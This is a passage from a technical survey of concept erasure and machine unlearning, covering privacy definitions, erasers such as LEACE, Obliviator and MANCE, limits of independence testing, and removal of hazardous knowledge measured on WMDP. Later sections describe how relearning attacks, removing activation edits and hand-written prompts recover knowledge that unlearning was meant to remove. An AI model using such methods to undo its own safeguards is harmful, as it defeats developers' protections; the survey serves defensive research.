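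One earlier definition compared the attacker with the best fixed guess. In this example, guessing the Mona Lisa always succeeds, so no attacker can do better, and even a model that leaks private photographs of ordinary people passes. Cohen and colleagues fix this by comparing each attacker with itself. Let $S$ be the real dataset, $T$ a fresh one from the same population, and $z$ the attacker's reconstruction after seeing the output computed from $S$. Write $R(S,z)=1$ when $z$ counts as a correct reconstruction of something in $S$. The condition is

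$$\Pr[R(S,z)=1] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R(T,z)=1] + \delta.$$

An attacker who reliably recovers a private photograph from $S$ violates the condition, because that photograph would almost never appear in $T$. Recovering the Mona Lisa doesn't violate it, since the painting appears in both. This property is called "Narcissus resiliency" because the attacker competes with its own reflection, and differential privacy has been shown to be a special case of it.

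Like the Mona Lisa, a widely documented fact about pathogens would appear in any large collection of web pages, so a model could resist reconstruction in this sense and still explain the fact to anyone who asks.

A newer definition is weaker still. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes rows of random bits, splits each row into pairs, and publishes only whether the two bits in each pair are equal. An attacker with no other information can't guess noticeably more than half the bits in any row. But an attacker with a long list of candidate rows that includes the real ones can identify them, because almost no other candidate fits the published pattern.

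Kaplan and colleagues doubt that this attacker has extracted anything, because the rows were already on the list. Their definition, "Bayesian extraction-safe", allows attackers to recover items they already knew a lot about. This permits more accurate statistics. For a table with $d$ columns, no differentially private method can in general publish useful averages of every column unless the number of people exceeds about $\sqrt{d}$. On the standard example behind that limit, exact averages meet the new definition with fewer people if the attacker has no side information. If the attacker has side information, exact averages fail, but a noisy version remains safe.

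This standard is reasonable for protecting verbatim training data but poor for a concept such as gender, because an attacker only needs to confirm which of two candidates is right.

### Definitions that name the secret

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proposed a framework called Pufferfish that lets the owner choose what to protect. The owner lists pairs of statements that an attacker should be unable to tell apart, such as "this person is a man" and "this person is a woman". The owner also lists the beliefs about the population that an attacker might hold. For each such belief $\theta$, each pair of secrets $s_1$ and $s_2$ that are possible under it, and each output $y$, the release must satisfy

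$$\Pr[M = y \mid s_1, \theta] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M = y \mid s_2, \theta].$$

The secret can now be a concept, and the condition covers every reader who holds one of the listed beliefs. The condition also measures how much a reader can learn by imputation. In the earlier example, 75 of 100 women were nurses and 25 of 100 men were. A release that gives each person's exact profession is three times as likely to list a woman as a nurse as it is to list a man as one, so its $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, even if the owner carefully erases everything else.

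The guarantee depends on the list of beliefs, so the bound may not hold if the real attacker knows of a correlation that the owner left out. Releases also don't combine as safely as they do under differential privacy. In the earlier exclusive-or example, the task label and the release each meet the condition with $\varepsilon = 0$, but together they reveal the concept exactly.

Attribute privacy, developed by Wanrong Zhang, Olga Ohrimenko and Rachel Cummings, applies this framework to properties of a whole dataset. A law firm might want to publish salary statistics without revealing what share of its partners are women. Adding enough noise to hide one partner wouldn't hide that share, so the firm has to set the noise by how strongly the published figures depend on the share. This requires a model of how gender and salary are related, and the protection depends on that model's accuracy. Attribute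 privacy comes closer to hiding a regularity than differential privacy does, but it protects a statistic about the group and doesn't guarantee that each partner's gender is unreadable.

The same approach could in principle cover hazardous knowledge. The two secrets might be "this compound is toxic" and "this compound is harmless", and the training procedure would have to produce nearly the same model in either case. But the owner would have to describe what the whole training set would look like if the compound were harmless. Accident reports, safety rules and papers about related compounds would all differ, and nobody has a credible model of such a training set.

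### Adding noise to each embedding

Local randomisation avoids these assumptions by adding noise to each person's data before anyone else receives them. The oldest version, randomised response, was developed for surveys on embarrassing subjects. Each person gives the true answer with probability three-quarters and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so $\varepsilon$ is $\ln 3$. No single answer reveals much, but a researcher can correct for the known error rate and estimate the total.

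For embeddings, the owner would treat the whole vector as one person's record. The bound then holds for any two texts, so it limits what any reader can learn about gender, whatever else they know. The owner only has to keep the vector's numbers within a fixed range.

If each of 768 numbers lies between −1 and 1, two vectors can differ by a total of 1,536, so with $\varepsilon = 1$ the Laplace mechanism has to add noise with an average magnitude of 1,536 to each number. Averaging the noisy vectors of a million people would still leave a typical error of about 2 in each number, as wide as the entire range. Other mechanisms and tighter limits on the vectors reduce the noise, but the condition still requires the embeddings of any two texts to look alike, including a nurse's and a surgeon's.

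An owner who only wants to hide gender could randomise just the part of the vector that reveals it. This would lose much less information, but it works only if the rest of the vector is independent of gender.

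## Guarantees against every reader, and what they cost

If a vector has the same distribution for men as for women, it is independent of gender, and no reader can use it to guess gender. LEACE makes only the two averages equal, which is a much weaker condition. Several newer erasers aim for equal distributions and come far closer than LEACE, but none provably achieves this on real embeddings, and no finite test can confirm that the distributions are equal.

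### From equal averages to equal distributions

Imagine a representation that is a single number. For both men and women it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, but the standard deviation is 1 for women and 3 for men. The averages match, so the number linearly guards gender and LEACE leaves it unchanged. Yet numbers far from zero, in either direction, mostly belong to men. The two curves cross where

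$$e^{-t^2/2} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,e^{-t^2/18}, \qquad t = \tfrac{3}{2}\sqrt{\ln 3} \approx 1.57.$$

A reader who guesses "man" whenever the number is more than 1.57 from zero correctly classifies 60% of men and 88% of women, or 74% of people if the groups are the same size.

An eraser could remove this difference in spread by equalising the covariances as well as the means. LEACE's proof then extends to quadratic readers, whose scores can include squares and products of pairs of numbers, because the average of such a score depends only on the means and covariances. The earlier four-point dataset has unequal covariances, since its two numbers always match in one class and always differ in the other. If both groups are normally distributed, equal means and covariances make their distributions identical.

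Other data can meet that condition and still reveal the concept. In one example, three numbers are each −1 or +1, all eight combinations are equally likely, and $Z$ is 1 when their product is +1. In both classes, every number has mean zero and variance one, and no two are correlated. Multiplying all three reveals $Z$ without error.

| What the groups share | Readers it stops | A reader it does not stop |
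|---|---|---|
| Means | Linear, under a convex loss | A cut-off on the distance from zero |
| Means and covariances | Quadratic, under a convex loss | The product of three numbers |
| The whole distribution | Every reader with the release alone | Someone who also knows a related fact |

### Why independence stops every reader

Let $E'$ be the edited representation that the owner releases, and let $g$ be any reader that turns it into a guess about $Z$. If $E'$ is independent of $Z$, the reader's accuracy is

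$$\sum_z \Pr(Z=z)\,\Pr(g(E')=z \mid Z=z) = \sum_z \Pr(Z=z)\,\Pr(g(E')=z) \le \max_z \Pr(Z=z).$$

The equality holds because the reader makes each guess equally often in every class. The right side is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. The argument holds however much computing power the reader has and however many labelled examples it has seen. It doesn't cover side information, so a reader who also has the task label can still recover the concept from a release that is independent of it, as in the exclusive-or example.

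Mutual information, $I(E';Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid E')$, measures how far a release $E'$ is from being independent of a concept $Z$. Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits, and the mutual information is zero exactly when the two are independent. With a balanced concept, even 0.01 bits is enough for a reader to be right almost 56% of the time. A release would also leak 0.01 bits if it revealed the concept with certainty for one person in 100 and revealed nothing about anyone else.

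An eraser that anyone can undo leaves mutual information unchanged, so a perfect eraser has to give some different inputs the same output. Simai and colleagues edited a language model's internal states to hide whether a prompt was toxic, using a reversible formula that matches means and covariances. New probes then detected toxicity 71.3% of the time, down from 86.8% before the edit. After the researchers reversed the formula, the probes scored 84.9%.

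In the example with two standard deviations, keeping only the sign of each number would erase gender perfectly. Plus and minus are equally likely for both men and women, so the sign is independent of gender. The sign still carries one bit of information about the original number, whereas a linear eraser would have to delete the number entirely.

### How much can survive perfect erasure

Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, derive a ceiling on what a perfect eraser can keep. They assume that the eraser sees only the representation $X$, not the concept label. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

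$$I(E';X) = I(E';Z) + I(E';X \mid Z).$$

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero, and the second can't exceed $H(X \mid Z)$, the uncertainty about the representation that remains once someone knows the concept. The release can therefore keep at most $H(X \mid Z)$ bits. A release that keeps more leaks at least one bit about the concept for each extra bit.

For a yes-or-no concept, this ceiling is at most one bit below the total. If a model had 1,024 equally likely embeddings, they would carry 10 bits, and the ceiling would be at least 9. Not every dataset allows an eraser to reach the ceiling, so perfect erasure can remove more information than the ceiling suggests.

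Chowdhury and colleagues describe a class of data for which an eraser can give two groups, such as women and men, the same distribution of outputs without using randomness. There are finitely many possible representations, no representation occurs in both groups, and the groups have the same list of probabilities. The eraser pairs each woman's representation with a man's representation of equal probability and gives both the same output. If the lists differ, the eraser can still make the distributions equal by assigning outputs at random with suitable probabilities, but it loses more information. Finding the best random assignment is computationally hard, so the researchers use an approximation.

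The ceiling limits how much information the release can carry, whatever that information is about. In the earlier example, 75 of the 100 women and 25 of the 100 men are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. If the representation consists of just profession and gender, the eraser can match the probabilities by pairing female nurses with male surgeons. The release then reveals only whether someone has the more common job for their gender, which is true of 75% of both groups. This erases gender perfectly and reaches the ceiling of 0.81 bits. But half of the people with the more common job are nurses, as are half of those with the less common job, so the release gives no information about profession.

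An eraser designed to preserve profession would do better, but it would still lose some accuracy. After perfect erasure, any classifier must label the same share $q$ of men and women as nurses. It is then wrong about at least $|0.75 - q|$ of the women and $|q - 0.25|$ of the men. These two shares add up to at least 0.5, so with groups of equal size the overall error is at least 25%, compared with zero before the edit. If men and women were equally likely to be nurses, the minimum error would be zero.

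In experiments on synthetic data, Chowdhury and colleagues' eraser showed no leakage. It kept as much information as theoretically possible when the groups had matching probabilities, and less when they didn't. The researchers also erased gender from word vectors and religion from OpenAI embeddings of online comments. There they had to estimate the distributions from samples, so the guarantee of perfect erasure no longer applied, but their method leaked less than its competitors.

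### Obliviator and its measure of dependence

Training an eraser for independence requires a measure of dependence that a computer can calculate from samples. Akbari and colleagues use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. It starts with a kernel, which might give a score close to 1 for neighbouring vectors and close to 0 for vectors far apart. With $n$ people, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} \tilde K_{ij}\,L_{ij}.$$

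$\tilde K_{ij}$ is the similarity between the released vectors of people $i$ and $j$, adjusted for how similar each is to everyone else. $L_{ij}$ is 1 if the two people share the concept and 0 if they don't. The sum is large when people with similar vectors tend to belong to the same group. For suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian, the population value is zero only if the vectors and the concept are independent.

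A low HSIC value can be misleading, because shrinking every vector by the same factor makes a fixed kernel score all of them as similar. HSIC then falls towards zero even though the vectors still hold the same information. Simai and colleagues, who also train with HSIC, rescale the vectors to a fixed length so that training can't lower HSIC just by shrinking them.

Akbari and colleagues' eraser, Obliviator, repeats two steps:

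1. Train a neural network, the encoder, to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept. The same training keeps HSIC high between the output and the original representation, and between the output and the task labels if the owner has them.
2. Look for functions of that output that best track the information worth keeping, while excluding any whose values correlate with the concept. The values of these functions become the next encoder's input.

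A reader could recover the concept from the output of earlier kernel erasers by using a different kernel, so Obliviator is designed to prevent this.

The researchers tested it on the biographies and on two sets of tweets, where the concept was race as inferred from dialect. On ordinary BERT embeddings, without task labels, it brought their strongest nonlinear probe close to chance. The best earlier method left probes 8 to 12 percentage points above chance.

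### Density matching

Saillenfest and Lemberger compare the groups' distributions directly. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, uses a kernel $k$. For women's vectors $x, x'$ and men's vectors $y, y'$ after the edit, it is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

The result is positive if two women, or two men, are on average more similar than a woman and a man. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

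Their eraser is a projection, which deletes some directions and leaves the rest alone. The user chooses how many directions to keep, and training looks for a set in which the discrepancy is small. The better version first applies a form of LEACE, because training alone sometimes leaves a strong linear signal behind. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested it on BERT embeddings of the biographies with small neural networks as probes:

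| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM (2022) | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM (2023) | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Density matching, 150 directions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Density matching, 50 directions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Chance | 53.5% | 33.5% |

The version that keeps 150 directions hides gender about as well as KRaM and preserves 14 more points of profession accuracy. Going from 150 to 50 directions lowers gender accuracy by less than 2 points and profession accuracy by more than 11.

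The method did worse on tweets. Probes detected race 57.2% of the time and sentiment accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 53.7% and 73.9% for both FaRM and KRaM. A projection can hide a concept only by deleting whole directions, so it loses a lot of information when the concept is spread across many directions in nonlinear patterns.

### A conditional autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder turns an embedding into a code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the embedding from that code. Simai and colleagues also give the decoder the concept label. The code then doesn't have to carry gender for the decoder to succeed, and a penalty discourages it from doing so. For an encoder $e$ and a decoder $d$, training minimises

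$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X - d(e(X), Z)\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(X), Z),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The erased representation is the code $e(X)$, which has 512 numbers.

Their theorem treats each embedding as a combination of the concept $Z$ and some other content $U$, written $X = f(U, Z)$, where different combinations always give different embeddings. It makes three further assumptions:

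- $U$ is independent of $Z$.
- The decoder rebuilds every embedding exactly.
- The code is independent of $Z$.

The code then keeps $H(X \mid Z)$ bits, the maximum that Chowdhury and colleagues derived. Their proof is for discrete data, but embeddings are continuous.

The protection against readers comes entirely from assuming that the code is independent of $Z$. The theorem adds that such a code keeps as much other information as possible. It doesn't show that training produces independence.

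In the example of nurses and surgeons, the assumption about $U$ rules out profession, because profession depends on gender. $U$ could instead be whether someone has the more common job for their gender. That meets the assumption, but it makes the ideal code useless for telling nurses from surgeons.

In a simulation, Simai and colleagues created data with three other features and made the concept depend on one of them to varying degrees. A neural network probe for the concept stayed at chance throughout. The code preserved the two unrelated features almost perfectly, but lost more of the related one as the dependence grew. Erasure can therefore work when $U$ and $Z$ are related, but it also removes whatever they share.

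Simai and colleagues also compared their method with Obliviator on the biographies. They used embeddings from four language models and the same procedure for both erasers. The profession scores compare the two methods at roughly equal gender accuracy, and Obliviator's range covers versions with and without profession labels.

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession: autoencoder | Profession: Obliviator |
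|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Always guessing "man" scores 53.7%, so the LLaMA result is still well short of erasure. The researchers trained five versions of each eraser and reported the one with the best trade-off, which probably makes all the scores somewhat optimistic. We also can't tell from these figures how the autoencoder compares with density matching's 65.5%, because Simai and colleagues used a deeper network as their probe.

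Additional probes gave mixed results. On the BERT biographies, three other kinds of probe scored between 54.3% and 56.8%. On one of the tweet datasets, where chance is 50.1%, a neural network detected race 52.9% of the time, but a method that looks at the nearest vectors reached 57.3%.

### MANCE

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, edit each vector in small steps. They assume that natural embeddings occupy a small, structured part of the space of possible vectors, and that an edit does less damage if it stays there. Each round works as follows:

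1. Use a nonlinear probe for the concept to find the direction in which each vector's prediction changes fastest. The probe gets retrained from scratch every eight rounds.
2. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among the unedited embeddings, and work out the main directions in which they vary.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along those directions of natural variation.
4. Reduce the vector's component along the result, moving it by no more than a set fraction of the distance to its neighbours.

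The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the largest differences in covariance. Later rounds address patterns that those two edits leave behind.

Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE++ on embeddings from 13 language models and three concepts: gender, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a response was safe. This gave 39 combinations of model and concept. They limited how much each eraser could reduce accuracy on another property, such as profession. With a limit of 3 points, MANCE++ left new probes at chance on average in the 37 combinations where it stayed within the limit. LEACE left them 18.6 points above chance. A version of MANCE++ that took steps of similar size without the restriction to natural variation left them 9.8 points above chance and met the limit in only 30 combinations.

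With a limit of 5 points, MANCE++ reached chance for gender on 12 of the 13 models, and Obliviator reached it on none. The wider comparison with Obliviator is harder to interpret because one table in the paper shows Obliviator within the strictest limit in 13 combinations, while another shows it within that limit in all 39.

The test was also fairly easy to pass. The probe was a small network trained for at most 200 steps on 7,200 examples. The researchers defined "chance" as within half a point of the majority guess, but with 2,400 test examples, the margin of error is about 2.8 points by Hoeffding's inequality. They also appear to have used the test scores to choose the best round for each eraser, which favours methods that produce many rounds. Avitan and colleagues describe their results as measurements with a fixed probe, not guarantees.

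### Why no finite test can certify independence

Simai and colleagues also tested their codes for independence without relying on a probe. They calculated the HSIC between codes and labels, then shuffled the labels 500 times and recalculated it. If the real value is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the test rejects independence. On one set of tweets they ran it on 20 separate samples of each size:

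| People per sample | Rejections, unedited BERT | Rejections, erased codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

If the codes were independent, chance would produce about one rejection in 20, so 13 rejections are clear evidence that they weren't. An auditor with data on only 1,000 people would not have detected the dependence.

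A larger sample would have detected this pattern, but no sample is large enough to detect every pattern. For example, a release could be a random number between 0 and 1, written in binary, with gender recorded in one of its digits. Someone who knows which digit to read is always right. An auditor who doesn't know has to search, and the more digits they check, the more likely one is to match gender in the sample by accident. To avoid false alarms, the auditor has to require stronger evidence as the search widens, and the search has no end because the number has infinitely many digits.

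*Optimal rates for independence testing via U-statistic permutation tests* (Berrett, Kontoyiannis and Samworth, 2020) proves that no test of independence for continuous data can detect every strong dependence. If a test wrongly rejects independence at most 5% of the time, then at any sample size there is some strongly dependent distribution for which it rejects independence barely more than 5% of the time. A different test designed for that distribution would detect the dependence easily.

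Computers store only finitely many digits, but a BERT embedding still holds about 12,000 bits. If every string of those bits were equally likely, the same theorem would leave any test on 5,000 people with almost no power to detect some patterns that reveal the concept completely.

Tests can have guaranteed power if the auditor assumes that the concept depends smoothly on the vector, so that small changes in the vector rarely change the concept. Berrett and colleagues construct such a test, and Akbari and colleagues make a similar assumption when they estimate HSIC from samples. *BET on Independence* (Zhang, 2016) checks for patterns in the numbers' leading binary digits. *The Binary Expansion Randomized Ensemble Test (BERET)* (2019) extends this to vectors by combining many random projections.

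Smoothness is a reasonable assumption about embeddings from ordinary training. It is less safe after an eraser has minimised HSIC, because the remaining dependence may be of a kind that HSIC barely detects. An auditor should therefore test with a different measure from the one used in training.

Estimating mutual information doesn't avoid the problem, because *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (2020) shows that no method can estimate it accurately from samples in general. It is also hard to confirm how much useful information survived. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that without assumptions about the data, the amount anyone can confirm with high confidence grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. For real embeddings, Chowdhury and colleagues therefore measured how well a network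 could rebuild the originals.

### Two views of the cost

Perfect erasure has to remove any useful content that depends on the concept. For two groups of equal size, adding up the absolute differences between the groups' rates for each task label and dividing by four gives a lower bound on the error of any classifier that uses a perfectly erased release. In the example of nurses and surgeons, the rates differ by 0.5 for each label, so the error is at least 25%.

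Experiments on photographs of celebrities show a similar pattern. Avitan and colleagues erased 40 attributes one at a time while trying to preserve five others. Under the stricter of two limits on damage, MANCE++ succeeded for 39 attributes when the other five were weakly correlated with the erased one. When they were strongly correlated, as lipstick is with gender, it stayed within the limit for only 19.

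Akbari and colleagues are more optimistic about how much accuracy erasure must sacrifice. When they gave Obliviator embeddings from DeepSeek, a much larger model than BERT, along with the profession labels, it erased gender with only a mild loss of accuracy in predicting profession. They conclude that the trade-off may reflect how a particular model represents people, not a necessary link between gender and profession. More capable models may store the two more separately, so erasing gender would remove less information about profession.

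The comparison by Simai and colleagues only partly supports this. With Obliviator, profession accuracy on DeepSeek was at most about 70%, compared with almost 85% on the unedited embeddings. Their own autoencoder lost 8 or 9 points on DeepSeek and 6 or 7 on BERT, so the larger model had no clear advantage.

Both views can be right about different parts of the loss. The minimum error depends only on how the concept and the task are related in the population, and no model or eraser can get below it. Any further loss comes from the representation or the eraser, and better methods may recover it. Akbari and colleagues' experiment with skewed data probably involved both kinds of loss. They selected tweets so that 80% of the happy ones, but only 20% of the sad ones, were in African-American English, and erasing race then reduced sentiment accuracy more. They attribute the larger drop to a biased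 estimate of dependence. But with that skew and equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, perfect erasure would limit any sentiment classifier to 70% accuracy.

Auditors can also use this limit as a quick check that needs only the labels. If someone reports 75% sentiment accuracy on such data from a release that is supposedly independent of race, either the accuracy is overstated or the release still contains information about race.

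## When the hazardous knowledge is in the weights

Even a perfect eraser protects only the vectors it has edited. Someone who downloads a language model gets its weights and can use them to compute a new vector for any input. The weights also store facts that the input doesn't mention. If a user asks when the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded, the answer, 1948, has to come from the weights because it isn't in the question.

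### Recognising a subject and knowing the answers

Suppose an eraser removes the property "this text is about the WHO" from a model's activations. Probes can no longer distinguish such questions from others, and the model probably answers them badly, because its later layers no longer receive information about the topic. But the weights that link the WHO to 1948, its founding year, haven't changed, so anyone who switches the eraser off can recover the date. A model can also recognise a chemistry question without storing any chemistry, as people who know no chemistry can, so a probe that detects a subject doesn't prove that the weights contain knowledge of it.

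Li and colleagues used a more relevant probe, one for the correct answer to a multiple-choice question rather than for the question's subject, but it still read only what the edited model computed for that question. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that hand-written prompts can still get RMU-edited models to reveal information that such probes miss.

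Nobody appears to have published a test of LEACE itself on hazardous knowledge. The closest relative is the method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, which inserts a matrix after some of the model's layers, so that each activation $h$ becomes $(I+E)h$. A formula chooses $E$ to push activations on hazardous text away from vectors that would make the original answers more likely. To protect the model's other abilities, $E$ can act only along directions that harmless text barely uses. If the columns of $H$ are the activations on harmless text, the edit changes them by at most

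$$\|EH\| \le \sqrt{\gamma}\,\|E\|,$$

where the developer sets the threshold $\gamma$. The method lowers scores on hazardous questions further than RMU does. But this bound covers only the knowledge that the developer wants to keep, and nothing comparable limits what a reader could recover about the rest. If hazardous text used only the directions that harmless text also uses, the edit couldn't change it at all.

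*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes another edit to activations. The edit lowered a model's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered its general knowledge score by less than a point.

Both methods leave the original weights unchanged. They can protect a model on a company's servers as long as the company keeps the edit in place, but someone with a copy of the weights can remove the edit. The company could merge the matrix into a neighbouring layer, leaving no separate part to remove, but further training might still reverse its effect.

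### The WMDP questions

Most of this research measures success with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of questions from Li and colleagues. Publishing a test made of dangerous facts would have helped attackers, so the experts who wrote the questions asked about knowledge that leads up to those facts, is closely related to them or forms one component of them. This is like judging whether someone can bake a wedding cake by asking what baking powder does. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the project cost over $200,000. According to *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), the benchmark now has 3,668 questions, with 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security.

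There is some evidence that the proxy works. Li and colleagues held back 122 biosecurity questions that were too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

But multiple-choice scores also depend on skill at taking tests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biosecurity questions, so a model could score well above 25% without knowing any biology. They made a harder version by dropping every question that three other models could guess from the answer options alone, which left 868 questions. In another version, the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others.

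### How RMU, ELM and in-parameter erasure work

RMU retrains part of a model to scramble what it computes about hazardous text. Let $h$ be the activation at a chosen layer, $h_0$ the original model's activation on the same text, $u$ a random direction and $c$ a scaling constant. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}\,\|h - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\,\|h - h_0\|^2.$$

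The first term pushes activations on every hazardous text towards the same random vector, and the second keeps activations on harmless text close to the original ones. The earlier version, CUT, used the difference between activations for "you are a novice" and "you are an expert" instead of a random vector. Li and colleagues changed the weights of only three layers, so any fact stored in another layer stayed there. The method also removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology, a neighbouring subject, though it preserved college biology.

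Gandikota and colleagues' method, ELM, uses the model's own idea of what a novice would write. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, train the edited model to match the target

$$P^*(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(x \mid \text{novice})}{P(x \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta},$$

where $P(x)$ is the original model's probability for a text and $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the model is choosing between 1948 and 1949. It gives 1948 a probability of 90%, both normally and when the prompt describes an expert, but only 50% when the prompt describes a novice. With $\eta = 1$, the two years become equally likely. With $\eta = 2$, 1949 gets 90%. The model would then usually be wrong, and anyone who knew this could work out the right answer.

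ELM reduced the biosecurity score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 71.2% to 33.3%, while RMU reduced it only to 49.4%. ELM also reduced the 70-billion-parameter version's score from 82.4% to 33.7%. In a smaller model, linear probes scored near chance at every layer after ELM. Gandikota and colleagues still warn that their tests could miss remaining knowledge and give developers a false sense of security.

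In-parameter erasure edits the stored facts more directly. Much of a language model's factual knowledge seems to be in its MLP layers, each of which outputs a weighted sum of stored vectors, $\sum_i a_i v_i$. The input determines the coefficients $a_i$, but the vectors $v_i$ are part of the weights. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) break each vector into simpler features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network. They find the features that make words about a concept (such as "birdie" and "putter" for golf) more or less likely, reverse those features, and write the edited vectors back into the model.

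The test covered 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball and uranium, with 50 open-ended questions about each. On average, the edited Llama 3.1 model kept 7.7% of its original accuracy on the erased concept, and the edited Gemma 2, a smaller model, kept 14.3%. The method works only if the autoencoder has found clear features for the concept. It worked well on baseball but less well on uranium, whose features were less clear. The method also doesn't edit the attention layers, which may store some facts too.

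### When the weights contain no answer

Low scores can't show whether these methods removed facts or made them harder to reach, so Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of the weights. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The method has fully removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0.$$

The condition is that the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different if the founding year had been 1949 instead of 1948 and the training text had said so. A model that refuses to answer fails if the year is still in its weights, and so does a model that always says 1949 because 1948 is correct.

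Like independence for embeddings, this condition rules out every attack, including any amount of retraining, unless the attacker's own data help reveal the answer.

Nobody can check the condition directly for a real fact, because that would require training many models in worlds where the answer was different. The condition also applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess.

### Testing with held-out facts

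Deeb and Roger therefore designed an indirect test. One of their datasets lists major 20th-century events and their years. They divided such facts into five groups of 157 and had a model unlearn all five. An attacker then retrains the model on four groups and asks it about the fifth.

The facts are nearly independent, so learning the years of some events should not teach the model the years of others. If the model can then answer questions about the fifth group, that knowledge must already have been in its weights. As a check, Deeb and Roger ran the same attack with made-up birthdays that the model had never seen. The best score was 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

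Retraining can also improve a model's skill at answering this type of question. For a fair baseline, they gave the original model the same retraining and calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

They tested RMU and two other methods, one that raises the model's loss on the facts and one that trains it on wrong answers. For facts learned during the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. Most of the information was therefore still in the weights.

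The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much was recovered, because it includes questions a model could get right by guessing. If the retrained original scored 64%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 56%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model would have regained about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing.

The result was different when Deeb and Roger first taught a model the made-up birthdays and then had it unlearn them. RMU again failed, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35%. Recently added facts may be easier to remove than facts from the original training, so a test that uses only added facts can make a method look better than it is.

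A low recovery rate after retraining on some of the facts would not prove that the rest were removed, because each fact could be hidden in a different way. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practising one part of a skill helps with the others.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods do better on versions of this test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues retrained their edited models on text about the erased concept that didn't contain the answers to the test questions. Gemma 2 regained 51.5% of its original accuracy and Llama 3.1 regained 65.4%. The same retraining restored 79.4% and 93.2%, respectively, after RMU, and 85.4% and slightly more than 100% after ELM.

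Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied Deeb and Roger's test to Llama 3.1 and a filtered set of WMDP cybersecurity questions:

| | Cybersecurity, after unlearning | Cybersecurity, after retraining on other facts | General knowledge, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 57.6% | not tested | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
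| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

MLP Breaking trains the MLP layers to produce outputs unrelated to their original ones. CIR removes the most common directions from each training update. Xiao and colleagues add MCU, which concentrates the damage in directions along which activations vary little.

They explain why this should help with a simplified model of training. After $T$ steps of retraining, the attacker has reversed roughly a share

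$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

of the change along direction $k$, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations in that direction and $c$ is a constant. By the time the attacker has reversed 95% of the change along one direction, they have reversed only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Older methods mostly change the high-variance directions, which are the quickest to restore.

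Retraining brought back 91% of the original model's advantage over guessing after RMU, but only 20% with the best combination. The remaining advantage of 6.6 points is about as large as the one in Deeb and Roger's check with birthdays the model had never seen, so it isn't clear evidence that the answers survived. This is progress on their test, but an attack that the developers didn't anticipate could still recover more.

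Weaker unlearning methods remain easy to reverse. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests NPO, an older method, on the WMDP biosecurity questions. Retraining on only 60 samples of related text raised the model's score to 63%, close to the 64–65% that other researchers report for the same model before unlearning. So few samples could hardly have taught it the answers to more than a thousand questions. When a sturdier version of NPO was used, the model scored 36% after the same attack.

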